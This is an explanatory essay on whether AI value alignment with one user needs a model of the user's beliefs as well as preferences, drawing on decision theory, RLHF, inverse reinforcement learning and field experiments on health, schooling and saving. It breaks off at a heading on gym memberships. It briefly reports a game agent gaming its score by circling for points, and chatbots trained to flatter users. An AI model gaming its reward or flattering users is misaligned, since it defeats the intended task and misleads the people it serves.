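# Whether value alignment requires modelling what users believe, not only what they prefer

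## What does it mean to align an AI with one person?

AI value alignment is the attempt to build AI systems whose behaviour fits human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates the technical question of how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do from the normative question of which values to encode. In a survey for the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe alignment as a continuing process between people and machines that must manage the cognitive limits of both.

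Much of the debate is about whole societies, but this section covers the narrower case of one person and one AI system. An assistant that books a flight, drafts a savings plan or answers a question about a medicine has to act on some idea of what its user wants. People choose based on both what they want and what they believe, so a system that tracks only their wants may misread them. The question is whether the system must also represent their beliefs.

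Serving one user well is only part of alignment. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) identify four parties to alignment: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can be loyal to its user and still harm others. But the question of whether an assistant must model beliefs as well as preferences already arises with a single user.

### Wants, beliefs and choices

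Suppose someone setting out on a long walk is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She wants to stay dry, and she would rather not carry anything. These are *basic preferences*, things she wants for their own sake. She also thinks it will probably rain. This is a *belief*, something she takes to be true, and she might express it as a probability of 0.6. Her basic preferences and her belief together lead her to want the umbrella. This is a *derived preference*, because she doesn't want the umbrella for its own sake. If she learns that the rain has passed, she will no longer want to carry it, but she will still want to stay dry as much as before.

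Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* (2023) that new information sometimes changes what people want, but that sometimes their basic wants change instead. A single preference can also be partly basic and partly based on a belief. For example, a man may run both because he enjoys it and because he believes it protects his heart. If he learns that he was wrong about his heart, he has one less reason to run, but he still enjoys running.

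Decision theory, the formal study of choice, combines beliefs and preferences in one formula. List the ways the world might be (the *states*), give each a probability, and give a number, a *utility*, to how good the result of an act would be in each state. Then multiply and add:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over all possible states *s*, of the probability of *s* times the value of what *a* leads to in *s*. According to the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

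In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. If the walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.6, taking it scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If she thinks the chance is 0.3, leaving it scores 7, so she leaves it. The two options score the same when the chance is 0.5. Her choice can also change while her belief stays at 0.6. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 4 to her, getting wet 2 and walking in the sun without it 8. She ranks the three outcomes in the same order as before, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. So a walker without an umbrella may expect sunshine, or she may not mind the rain much.

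In the formula, P can stand for an objective chance or for a person's degree of belief. Here it stands for her degree of belief, because that is what leads her to reach for the umbrella. If her belief is wrong, the act that looks best to her may in fact be a poor one. Expected utility is a theory of how people *should* choose, and in many real situations it fails to predict how they do choose. This is a problem for any machine that relies on it to interpret them.

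Economists have often tried to leave mental states out of their accounts of preference. A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from a choice. In the simplest version, if someone picks X when Y was also available, she likes X at least as much as Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences this way, without any reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports an objection that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. A choice between two sweets may come straight from a liking for one of them, but a student's choice of university course depends both on what she thinks the course will lead to and on how much she would value that outcome.

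### How machines learn what someone wants

Having a machine pursue a programmer's written description of what a user wants can easily go wrong. In the computer game CoastRunners, designers set an artificial agent to maximise its score, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. *Value learning* instead aims to have an AI learn what people value from what they do, say or approve of, including their purchases, corrections, ratings and stated wishes. Gabriel warns that people can be mistaken in what they do and in what they already believe, so learning from their existing choices cannot by itself make an AI ethical. This warning applies to all of these kinds of evidence.

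*Inverse reinforcement learning* is one technique for this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system is given a *reward function*, a rule that scores each outcome or step, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse method infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates it with an expert's routes through a city. The program assumes a reward function with adjustable weights (for travel time or tolls, say), searches for the weights that best explain the routes, and can then use the result to plan new routes. Its evidence about the person is a record of behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that record is a list of pairs, each containing the situation the person was in and the action she took, but not what she thought. A driver who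 never uses a certain bridge may dislike it or believe that it is closed. Even apart from beliefs, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is a standard way of training chatbots. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After many such comparisons, a second model learns to predict the raters' picks, and training pushes the chatbot towards responses that this second model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the second model but still train on comparisons. Each comparison provides little information. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a formal study of why chatbots flatter their users, treats each piece of feedback as a single label, 1 for "preferred" and 0 for "not preferred". The feedback also doesn't have to come from the person the chatbot will serve. Gabriel and colleagues note that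 raters' preferences can determine how a model treats people quite unlike them.

### What an AI could be aligned with

All three approaches leave open what the system should do with what it learns. Gabriel sets out six possible targets, mostly with one person and one AI in mind.

| Target | What the AI does | Do the user's beliefs enter the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | No |
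| Expressed intentions | What the user means it to do | No |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows that they prefer | No |
| Informed preferences | What a rational and informed version of the user would want | Yes, beliefs about the facts |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for the user | No |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by the lights of the individual or society | Only beliefs about what is good or right |

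Informed preferences are the only target whose definition depends on what the user knows about the world, but Gabriel also uses false beliefs to argue against the simpler targets. An intention can be misinformed. People reveal preferences for things that harm them, sometimes because they do not know the harm will follow. Gabriel takes up the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have lived with deprivation may reconcile themselves to it. They want less, in part because they wrongly believe they are entitled to hope for no more. This mistake is about oneself, and it would be very hard to spot from behaviour alone, since the person asks for little.

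Informed preferences deal with such cases, but the designer has to correct the preferences that people actually show, and nobody has observed the corrected ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences likewise says there seems to be no easy way to work out "ideally considered" preferences from someone's actual preferences and circumstances. Better information also does not guarantee better aims, since a fully informed person can still want to hurt somebody.

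Aligning an AI with a person's interests avoids the problem of interpreting preferences that rest on mistaken beliefs, because it does not depend on what the person wants. Gabriel sees much merit in this approach but thinks it incomplete, since something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it. He favours principles that people with different moral views could endorse. In a later book-length study, Gabriel and colleagues give a more modest account of alignment with a user, in which the assistant should benefit the user, at the user's request, and in the way the user expects. An expectation is also a belief, though this one is about the assistant. They also ask whether an assistant should follow instructions that rest on a factual mistake, which is close to the problem here.

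### Whose beliefs?

"Belief" can refer to three things in this discussion, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose the walker asks an AI assistant to pack her bag.

The user thinks there is a 0.6 chance of rain. This *belief about the world* explains why she would have packed the umbrella herself.

The assistant has a fresh forecast that puts the chance of rain at 0.1. This is the *AI's own belief*, if "belief" can mean the probabilities a system acts on. With her original utilities, leaving the umbrella behind now scores 9, against 5 for taking it, so the assistant leaves it behind, although she would have taken it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as an open problem for "assistance games", formal models in which an AI tries to maximise a human's preferences. If the AI forms its own view of the world independently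 of the human's, and infers only the human's tastes from what it observes, the two can have exactly the same tastes and still decide differently.

Then somebody, who might be a paid annotator or the walker herself, rates the packing. Perhaps the rater marks the assistant down for forgetting the umbrella, when in fact it had checked the forecast. The rater's mistake is an *evaluator's belief about what the AI did*. Such a judgement often also depends on the evaluator's beliefs about the world. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, argues that feedback on factual answers favours whatever feels right given what the rater already believed.

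The question is about the beliefs of users and evaluators. The accuracy of the AI's own beliefs is mostly a matter of competence, and it doesn't settle whether alignment requires modelling what users believe. A system could forecast the weather perfectly without modelling its user's expectation of rain.

### What alignment research takes values to be

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment to find out what their authors mean by values. Of these papers, 79% neither define nor describe the term. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, and principles in only 9%. Openly or not, 87% rely on utility maximisation. The group of people whose values an AI should follow is left unspecified in 91%, and only 29 of the 94 report how many people supplied the ratings.

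The study's method limits how far these figures can be trusted. Smart and colleagues began with four highly cited papers from the line of work that made RLHF standard, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. Two annotators then read each paper against a list of thirteen questions. A sample that starts from RLHF will be full of preference data, and Smart and colleagues say the 87% is unsurprising because RLHF maximises a reward by design. A sample that started from a different line of work would probably give lower numbers. The 79% has a different weakness, which is low agreement between annotators. They agreed about three times in four on whether a paper defines value, but much of that agreement could be chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed more often, about 85% of the time, on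 whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles.

So the review is decent evidence that influential alignment papers treat preferences as the thing to learn. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the field's methods as typically treating what users do as a reliable guide to what they prefer. They say this assumption fails when users' biases depend on their beliefs. But none of the review's thirteen questions was about beliefs, so it doesn't count the papers that model them. The omission is a little odd, because in the economic theory to which Smart and colleagues trace utility maximisation, an agent has both preferences and probabilistic beliefs. RLHF takes the preferences from people but leaves the probabilities to the machine, with no separate place for the walker's own probability of 0.6.

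## Why might knowing someone's preferences not be enough?

Suppose two people each buy a $40 monthly supply of a food supplement to prevent the same illness. User A thinks a month's supply has a 0.5 chance of preventing the illness and would pay $100 to avoid it. User B thinks the chance is only 0.1 but would pay $500. Multiplying each person's estimate of the chance by what they would pay to avoid the illness gives $50 in both cases, so both would buy the supplement at any price below $50. A shop couldn't tell them apart by their purchases, whatever price it charged.

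Now suppose the true chance is 0.1, so that B was right and A was too hopeful.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the user gives the supplement of working | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value to the user of avoiding the illness | $100 | $500 |
| What the supplement seems to be worth | $50 | $50 |
| What it is worth at the true chance of 0.1 | $10 | $50 |
| Monthly gain or loss at a price of $40 | −$30 | +$10 |

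A should stop buying the supplement and B should keep buying it, although both have behaved the same way. For simplicity, the example assumes that neither user likes taking supplements for their own sake, and that a 0.1 chance of something worth $500 is worth exactly $50 to B. More realistic assumptions would change the figures, but the purchases would still depend on both belief and value.

A wrong guess about beliefs also leads to bad advice later. Suppose an AI assistant knows the true figure of 0.1 and assumes its users do too. Because A stops buying at $50, the assistant infers that avoiding the illness is worth $500 to A, five times the real amount. A monthly injection then becomes available for $200, with a 0.9 chance of preventing the illness. The assistant values it at 0.9 × $500 = $450 and recommends it to both users. This is good advice for B, but the injection is worth only $90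 to A, who loses $110 a month. If the assistant had assumed that everyone believes 0.5, it would have been right about A but would have wrongly advised B against the injection.

### The argument step by step

The argument for modelling beliefs goes like this:

1. What people choose depends on what they want and on what they believe.
2. So people who want different things can make the same choices, if their beliefs differ too.
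3. Many of the beliefs behind people's choices are false, and they vary from person to person.
4. An AI aligned with someone should serve her basic preferences, even where a false belief has led her to choose something that doesn't.
5. To do that, the AI has to know what she believes, and nothing else it could learn about her or tell her would do instead.
6. So an AI aligned with an individual must represent that individual's beliefs.

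It is close to common sense that choices depend on beliefs, and the supplement example shows how people who want different things can therefore make the same purchases. How many of the relevant beliefs are false, and how much they vary between people, are factual questions. The variation matters as much as the error, because if everyone overestimated the supplement just as A does, a designer could correct for it once without modelling any individual.

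The claim that an AI should serve basic preferences is a moral one, and people can reject it. An AI designed to follow instructions would order A's supplement, and some users would want nothing more from it. An AI designed to promote objective well-being might ignore all of A's preferences, even the basic ones.

The easiest step to attack is the claim that nothing but modelling users' beliefs would work. The assistant could tell both users that the true chance is 0.1. If they trusted the figure, A would drop the supplement and B would keep it, and the assistant would not need to work out what either had believed. The conclusion that an assistant must model beliefs therefore holds only if shortcuts like this fail often enough to matter.

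People who say that an AI needs to model beliefs may mean that it needs to know what someone believes to interpret their choices, that it needs to know this to decide what help or explanation to give, or that people's beliefs about themselves are part of what they value. Someone could accept any one of these three claims and reject the others.

### Beliefs as a way to read choices

Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. De Font-Reaulx (2023) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. If an AI already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably picked up the wrong can. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter from a book on economics and its methods, describes the general pattern, in which someone who prefers x to y may still pick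 y because she thinks she is choosing between y and some third thing.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that mistakes like Ben's are systematic, so choices can still reveal people's preferences once an observer understands the mistakes. They are responding to a worry among some economists that, if they allow for such mistakes, choices will no longer reveal preferences at all. The paper's main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads a fair coin is "due" to land tails.

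Suppose a woman has just seen a coin land heads six times in a row. She can bet on heads, which gives her a 0.55 chance of winning $1 if heads comes up, or on tails, which gives her a 0.45 chance of winning $1 if tails comes up. She bets on tails. If she cares only about winning the dollar, she must think the probability of tails is above 0.55. Next she chooses which fruit she will get on each result. She asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. An observer who knows about the gambler's fallacy can see that she always puts blueberries on the side she thinks is more likely, so she prefers blueberries. Without knowing about the fallacy, the observer would have to suppose that she has a peculiar taste for betting on change, and could conclude nothing about which fruit she prefers.

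Some methods for inferring people's preferences also account for their beliefs. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that infers people's preferences while allowing for their false beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) covers a case in which two simulated people have the same goals but choose differently because their beliefs differ. A method that accounts for this difference in beliefs recovers the same reward function from both.

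If a person's beliefs matter only for inferring their preferences from their choices, the AI needs those beliefs only until it has learned the preferences. Once it has learned that avoiding the illness is worth $100 to A, it can discard A's estimate of 0.5 and advise A using the true probability.

### Beliefs and the choice of help

An AI could know exactly what someone wants and still not know what to say to them. In *Health AI Needs Belief Models, Not Symptom Checkers*, Robert Ta imagines four patients with type 2 diabetes who have been given the same advice on diet, exercise and medication and don't follow it. One thinks diet won't help because diabetes runs in the family. Another has tried exercise before and got nowhere. A third thinks the side effects of the medication are worse than the disease, and the fourth feels fine and concludes that the disease can't be serious. Ta and Jonathan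 McCoy co-founded Epistemic Me, a start-up that builds software for modelling users' beliefs and so stands to profit if people accept the argument.

All four patients may want to stay healthy equally strongly, so a perfect model of their preferences would not distinguish them. But the patient who blames family history needs evidence that diet still makes a difference, and the one who feels fine needs to hear that diabetes damages organs before any symptoms appear. The AI therefore needs to know what each patient currently believes and notice when that changes.

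Ta's patients are invented, so they show only that tailored help is conceivable. A good leaflet could address all four objections at once, and a doctor could ask each patient what was stopping them. Only trials can show whether software that tracks beliefs does better, and Ta writes that long-term studies are still in progress.

The supplement fits this pattern too. The true chance is 0.1, which B already knows and A needs to be told. If it were 0.5, B would need to be told instead. B would then refuse to pay $60 for a supplement worth $250 a month to them.

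### Beliefs about oneself

Some beliefs people hold about themselves are ordinary predictions. Köszegi and Rabin describe a diner who bets, while hungry, that she will later choose a full meal, but then chooses only a starter because she is no longer hungry. Her choice shows that her belief about herself was false. "I could never stick to an exercise plan" is also a prediction, but it is harder to check because believing it may help make it true. An AI can treat such beliefs much as it treats beliefs about the weather.

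A stronger claim is that how people see themselves partly determines what counts as a good outcome for them. A retired teacher might see herself as someone who manages her own money. An AI that took over her savings might earn her a better return and still leave her worse off by her own standards. One could reply that she has a basic preference for running her own affairs, which a complete list of her preferences would include. That seems right in her case, since an outcome can include how it came about.

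The answer works less well when someone values holding the belief itself. A patient may want to go on believing that he will recover, and may prefer not to hear the odds. In the formula for expected utility, beliefs appear only in P, the probabilities. For this patient they also affect U, the utilities, because what he believes during his remaining months partly determines how good they are. Any description of his preferences therefore has to include his beliefs. Correcting a false belief helps A, but correcting this patient's would take away something he values.

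### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

Another reason to model beliefs, according to De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, is that an AI can only watch someone deal with a small sample of the things she cares about. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom, but few have ever been in a situation that would show it. De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the difficulty of inferring the rest of someone's values from those the AI has seen. Statistics help in some areas, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. They help much less with highly personal situations, and not at all with events that have never happened before.

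The proposed solution is that many values are derived preferences, as when Miriam wants a flu vaccination in order to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx puts this into a formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what *o* is worth to the person in itself. Each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes, according to her own beliefs, to some further outcome *xᵢ*. With a little algebra, the simple version of the Impact term becomes:

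Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

The first bracket is how much she cares about *x*, and the second is how much more likely she thinks *o* makes *x*. For the supplement, r is zero, and the Impact is $100 × 0.5 for A and $500 × 0.1 for B. If Miriam thought she was immune to flu, the second bracket would be zero and the vaccine would be worth nothing to her.

An AI with this structure can infer from Miriam's vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, and from that it can infer that she would welcome a new treatment nobody has yet offered her. An ordinary utility function doesn't allow these inferences, because it can record that she values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because it protects her from flu. De Font-Reaulx warns that an AI using inverse reinforcement learning may therefore conclude that she finds being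 vaccinated rewarding in itself. It might then keep booking flu vaccinations for her even after the virus had died out.

De Font-Reaulx's paper makes an argument but reports no working system or experiment. The structure reduces what an AI has to learn, but the AI still has to learn a person's basic values, and nobody knows how many a person has. Reasoning backwards from a choice also requires some prior knowledge of the person's beliefs. For example, Miriam may have had the injection only because she thought her employer required it.

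The formula also doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. The supplement is worth $50 using A's own probability of 0.5, which is what A thinks it is worth, but $10 using the true probability of 0.1, which is what A would think if better informed. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem with the example of a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe that smoking has negligible effects on health. De Font-Reaulx doesn't say whether an AI should help this person to smoke, but says that engineers and philosophers will have to work on such questions together.

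### Who wants AI to model individuals?

Epistemic Me makes the strongest form of the claim. In an interview for The Homebase's *Modeling Beliefs*, Ta said that nobody can build personalised or aligned AI "without modeling what people believe about themselves and their world". The company says its open-source toolkit lets developers add a model of the user's beliefs to an AI system. It says the AI coach in Don't Die, a longevity app from the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, uses the toolkit to adjust its suggestions, for instance based on whether a user believes that fasting works or that supplements are essential. In *The Missing Layer in AI Personalization*, a Homebase newsletter issue that presents the interview, Ta adds that alignment also requires understanding "belief drift", or how a person's beliefs change over time.

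These statements mix all three meanings of the claim and don't settle what the AI should do about a false belief. The Homebase recommends scoring an AI on "belief-congruence", or whether its suggestions match the user's worldview. An assistant that encouraged A to keep buying the supplement would score well on that measure. Yet Ta's article on diabetes recommends giving patients evidence against their mistaken beliefs, and the interview itself advises developers to base health advice on validated content. An assistant could use a model of A's beliefs either to correct A or to please A.

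*We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also calls for AI to represent more than a person's choices, but for a different purpose. It argues that many people, especially when the stakes are high, want an AI that reasons as they would "given sufficient time and information" and can honestly explain its reasoning. With enough information A would believe 0.1, so this AI would weigh things up in A's way but use better facts, and it might not need any record of the 0.5.

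An AI would need to know how a person makes decisions. Keswani and colleagues note that many alignment methods assume people add up weighted factors, but in interviews many people turned out to use rules with thresholds. For example, someone who buys only supplements that she thinks work at least half the time isn't multiplying each one's chance of working by the value of its benefit. An AI that assumed she was would misread her even if it knew her beliefs.

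Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States to find out whether people want such an AI. The researchers described three equally accurate systems: one that could not explain its decisions, one that explained them but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one with human-like reasoning. 86.6% of respondents said they could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the human-like system. In 5 of 16 specific areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting, a statistically significant majority preferred it.

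The 86.6% is weak evidence, because it is easy to imagine one such situation. The human-like system was also described as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person", who may not reason like the particular user. Other questions, about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, were more relevant. Over a quarter of participants rated it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter rated it very desirable. Most rated accuracy essential. So some people want AI that reasons like its user, but participants weren't asked whether they want an AI to track their present beliefs, including mistaken ones.

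### Could people just say which outcomes they want?

The assistant can ask A and B what they would pay to avoid the illness. They answer $100 and $500. It then multiplies each figure by the true chance that the supplement prevents the illness, and gives each of them the right advice without knowing what either believes about the supplement. The same method should work in general, because the expected utility formula assigns utilities to final outcomes and treats probabilities separately, so preferences over final outcomes don't depend on beliefs. This is a strong reply because it accepts that choices mix beliefs with values and denies only that an AI has to learn from choices.

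People mostly state preferences for means, such as a supplement, a pension or a certain share, rather than for the ends those means serve. These derived preferences can change when people's beliefs change, even if their ends stay the same. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a company that settles a lawsuit. Investors may then want its shares more or less than before, although they want money just as much.

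People may also not know which of their reasons is the final one. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on a man who exercises to keep his health, and who wants health because sickness is painful. His reasons stop only at pain, and few people trace their reasons that far when they tell an assistant what they want. Even "avoiding the illness" is not a final outcome. A may have said $100 because A expects a week in bed. If the illness lasts for months, the $100 is itself based on a false belief, which the assistant has adopted without noticing.

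A truly final outcome would have to include everything that matters to the person. Whether someone prefers coffee or beer depends on the time of day, the weather and what she is eating, and larger choices depend on far more. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI might learn human values, imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. She would much prefer the world without it, but the pictures don't draw her attention to it, so she ranks the two about the same. Her ranking reflects what she believes about the worlds after a brief look, so even a preference between whole worlds can rest on a mistake.

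Asking about outcomes therefore works best when the outcome is narrow and familiar, like a common illness, and less well as the stakes rise. It also leaves the assistant having to explain its advice to A, who gave a price of $100, was told that the supplement isn't worth buying, and still thinks it works half the time.

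## How much do beliefs about health, money and oneself change what people choose?

The two supplement buyers are invented, but the argument for modelling beliefs depends on real people also having false beliefs that differ from one person to the next. Those beliefs also have to affect what people choose. If people would choose the same thing after learning the truth, an AI could ignore their mistakes with little loss. Economists have looked for such effects among schoolchildren, savers and gym members, and have found large ones in some places and almost none in others.

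### Telling a new belief from a new preference

Suppose sales of a supplement halve in the month after a newspaper reports that it works only one time in ten. People may have stopped believing in it, been short of money that month, or grown tired of swallowing pills. We can't tell which from the sales figures alone.

An *information experiment* avoids the problem by giving a fact to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. The two groups therefore start with roughly the same preferences, incomes and habits, so any later difference in what they do should come from the fact one group heard. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews the use of this method in fields from finance to health, and explains that it is attractive because the researcher varies only one feature of the situation.

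Besides changing a belief, hearing a fact can remind people of a danger they already knew about, or hint at what the researchers would like them to do (an "experimenter demand effect"). So Haaland and colleagues also advise on how to measure people's beliefs and how much they change. If beliefs and behaviour both shift in the informed group, belief is a good candidate for the cause, but if only behaviour shifts, the session probably worked in some other way.

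When researchers can't run an experiment, they can ask people how likely they think different outcomes are and test how well the answers explain their choices. They can also look for choices whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits by so much that a mistake is the most likely explanation.

### Health: HIV and contraception

In *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (2011), the economist Pascaline Dupas reports her experiment in 328 primary schools in western Kenya. A charity worker visited 71 of the schools, picked at random, for 40 minutes each. She showed the eighth-grade class, whose pupils were about 15, a short cartoon about older men who pursue schoolgirls with gifts, then led a discussion and wrote on the blackboard how common HIV was in a nearby city, by age and sex. The rate was 4% among males aged 15 to 19 and 32% among men in their thirties. Only 29% of girls had thought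 that men over 25 were more likely to have HIV than teenage boys.

Over the following year, 5.4% of girls in the schools without a visit became pregnant or had a child. The rate in the visited schools was 1.5 percentage points (28%) lower. That estimate is shaky, because chance alone would produce a gap this large 5% to 10% of the time. The breakdown by partner's age is more informative. Pregnancies by men more than five years older fell by about 62% (90% confidence interval 29% to 92%), while pregnancies by partners closer in age hardly changed.

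A general fear of HIV should have reduced both kinds of pregnancy. Dupas argues that only a change in the girls' view of the *relative* risks could have turned them away from older men in particular. Her survey of girls who went on to secondary school is consistent with this. About 22% of those from visited schools reported a regular partner, against 12% of the others, but almost none of these partners were much older. But the cartoon portrayed older men as predators and didn't mention HIV, so it may have put girls off such men for reasons other than the figures. Dupas thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out. Because the first survey was anonymous, she also couldn't check whether the girls who changed their behaviour were the ones who had been mistaken about the risks.

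In a second programme in the same experiment, teachers at half of the schools trained to deliver the national HIV curriculum, which advised pupils to abstain until marriage. Pupils at these schools did better on tests of HIV knowledge but learned nothing about how the risk differed between partners, and pregnancies didn't fall.

A later experiment makes the Kenyan result harder to interpret. Dupas, Huillery and Seban (2017), in *Risk Information, Risk Salience, and Adolescent Sexual Behavior*, studied 318 junior high schools in Cameroon. Some classes had HIV lessons from their own teachers or from a visiting consultant, and some consultants added the material on older men. Other classes only took an hour-long anonymous quiz about HIV and their own behaviour, and were not given the answers. When the researchers surveyed 3,154 girls 9 to 12 months later, 9.5% of those in schools with no programme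 had been pregnant. The programmes lowered this rate by an average of 2.9 percentage points, or 30%. The quiz lowered it as much as the lessons did, and adding the message about older men made no further difference.

The quiz didn't improve the girls' knowledge, but it raised their estimates of the risk, which were already too high. The lessons improved knowledge but didn't change estimates of the risk. So pregnancies fell in the quiz group even though the girls' beliefs became less accurate. Dupas and colleagues suggest that thinking about the subject led girls to settle on a definite plan, usually abstinence. Something similar may have happened in Kenya. But a prompt to make plans doesn't obviously explain why Kenyan girls avoided older men and not boys their own age, so the blackboard figures probably influenced them too.

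Adeline Delavande took the other route and asked women what they believed. In *Pill, Patch, or Shot?* (Delavande, 2008), she combined women's own probabilities about contraceptives with the methods they had chosen. Her tool was a *random utility model*, which in its simplest form gives each method *m* a value:

Value(m) = Σₖ P(k given m) × u(k) + ε

Here *k* runs over the possible outcomes, such as pregnancy or an infection. P is the woman's own probability of that outcome if she uses the method, u is how much the outcome matters to her, and ε covers whatever the researcher can't see. The model assumes she picks the method with the highest value. Her answers supply P, so the researcher can estimate the values of u that best explain the choices. Without those answers, a woman who avoids the pill because she thinks it fails would look like one who doesn't much mind becoming pregnant.

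Effectiveness, protection against sexually transmitted diseases and a partner's disapproval mattered most in the women's choices. In an earlier version of the paper, Delavande reports that the women's expectations matched real outcomes on average but varied a great deal between individuals. Much as with the supplement buyers, a designer who looked only at the average would find nothing to correct, although many of the women were wrong.

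Delavande didn't change anyone's beliefs, however, and people may overstate a method's merits because they already use it. *Subjective expectations*, a study of contraception in Mozambique, reports that among women who want to avoid pregnancy but use no contraception, 44% give breastfeeding or infrequent sex as the main reason. The study starts from the possibility that some of these women underestimate their risk of pregnancy. If so, correcting the estimate might be enough to change what they do.

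### Money: staying at school and saving for old age

The best evidence that a belief changed a choice comes from the Dominican Republic, where most boys left school after the eighth grade. For *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), Jensen surveyed 1,500 households to find out what men earned. He then interviewed 2,250 eighth-grade boys at 150 schools and asked what they expected to earn in their thirties if they left school now, and if they finished secondary school. At a randomly chosen half of the schools, the interviewer ended by reading out the average earnings from the household survey. Jensen asked the boys about their expectations again four to six months later.

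| Monthly earnings in pesos | With primary school only | With secondary school | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What men aged 30 to 40 earned | 3,180 | 4,479 | 1,299 |
| What the boys expected at first | 3,516 | 3,845 | 329 |
| What informed boys expected later | 3,230 | 3,995 | 765 |
| What uninformed boys expected later | 3,583 | 4,001 | 418 |

At the start, the boys estimated the reward for finishing school at about a quarter of its measured size, and 42% expected no reward at all. The informed boys' later estimates were much closer to the measured reward. Nearly all of the difference between their estimates and the other boys' comes from the first column, because the informed boys had learned that leaving school early paid less than they thought.

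Over the next four years the informed boys completed 0.20 more years of schooling on average. They were about 4 percentage points more likely to return to school the following autumn, a borderline significant result. The effect on finishing secondary school was about 2 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Jensen checked most of the boys' accounts with their schools, so the boys probably weren't just telling interviewers what they wanted to hear.

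Because Jensen had also measured the boys' beliefs, he could estimate how much those beliefs affected schooling. A plain correlation would be misleading, since boys with high expectations may stay at school for other reasons, such as having better teachers. But the boys who heard the figures were chosen at random. Comparing their extra schooling with the increase in the reward they expected gives about 0.63 more years of school for every additional 1,000 pesos, assuming the figures affected schooling only through expectations.

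Jensen tried to test that condition by looking at boys whose expectations had risen by less than 1,000 pesos. If higher expectations caused the effect, the interview should have had little effect on these boys. He calls the effects in this group extremely small, but the estimate for years of schooling is 0.13, nearly two-thirds of the full effect. Many of these boys had also raised their expectations somewhat, so the test is weak evidence either way, and the before-and-after measurements are better evidence.

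How much people save for old age depends on a more personal belief, how long they expect to live. In the standard economic model, a saver weights next year's well-being by β × s, where β is her patience (a preference) and s is her estimate of her chance of being alive then (a belief). Other things being equal, a woman with β = 0.95 and s = 0.90 will save exactly as much as one with β = 0.90 and s = 0.95, because both products are 0.855. An observer who assumed that both women had accurate beliefs would call the first one impatient.

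For *YOLO* (2019), Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle asked about 4,500 Americans how likely they were to survive various periods. Young people were too pessimistic and old people too optimistic. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, 28-year-old women expected on average to live to 84, while official tables projected 86. Young respondents who gave more weight to rare disasters such as plane crashes were more pessimistic about their own survival.

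To estimate the effect of such errors, the researchers fed the survey answers into a simulation of saving over a lifetime. The simulated people reached retirement with 26% less savings than they would have had with accurate beliefs, and then spent those savings 27% more slowly. The simulation also matched real spending patterns much better with the mistaken beliefs than with the official survival rates. This is some evidence that the beliefs affect what real households do, but the model assumes that people act on the beliefs they report in a survey.

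The direct evidence is that people who were pessimistic about how long they would live were more likely to save nothing. This correlation was at least as strong as the one between saving and financial literacy, and it held after allowing for income, education and attitude to risk. Heimer and colleagues are cautious about calling it cause and effect, and they thought it would be unethical to run an experiment that altered people's beliefs about their own deaths.

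### Oneself: the unused gym membership

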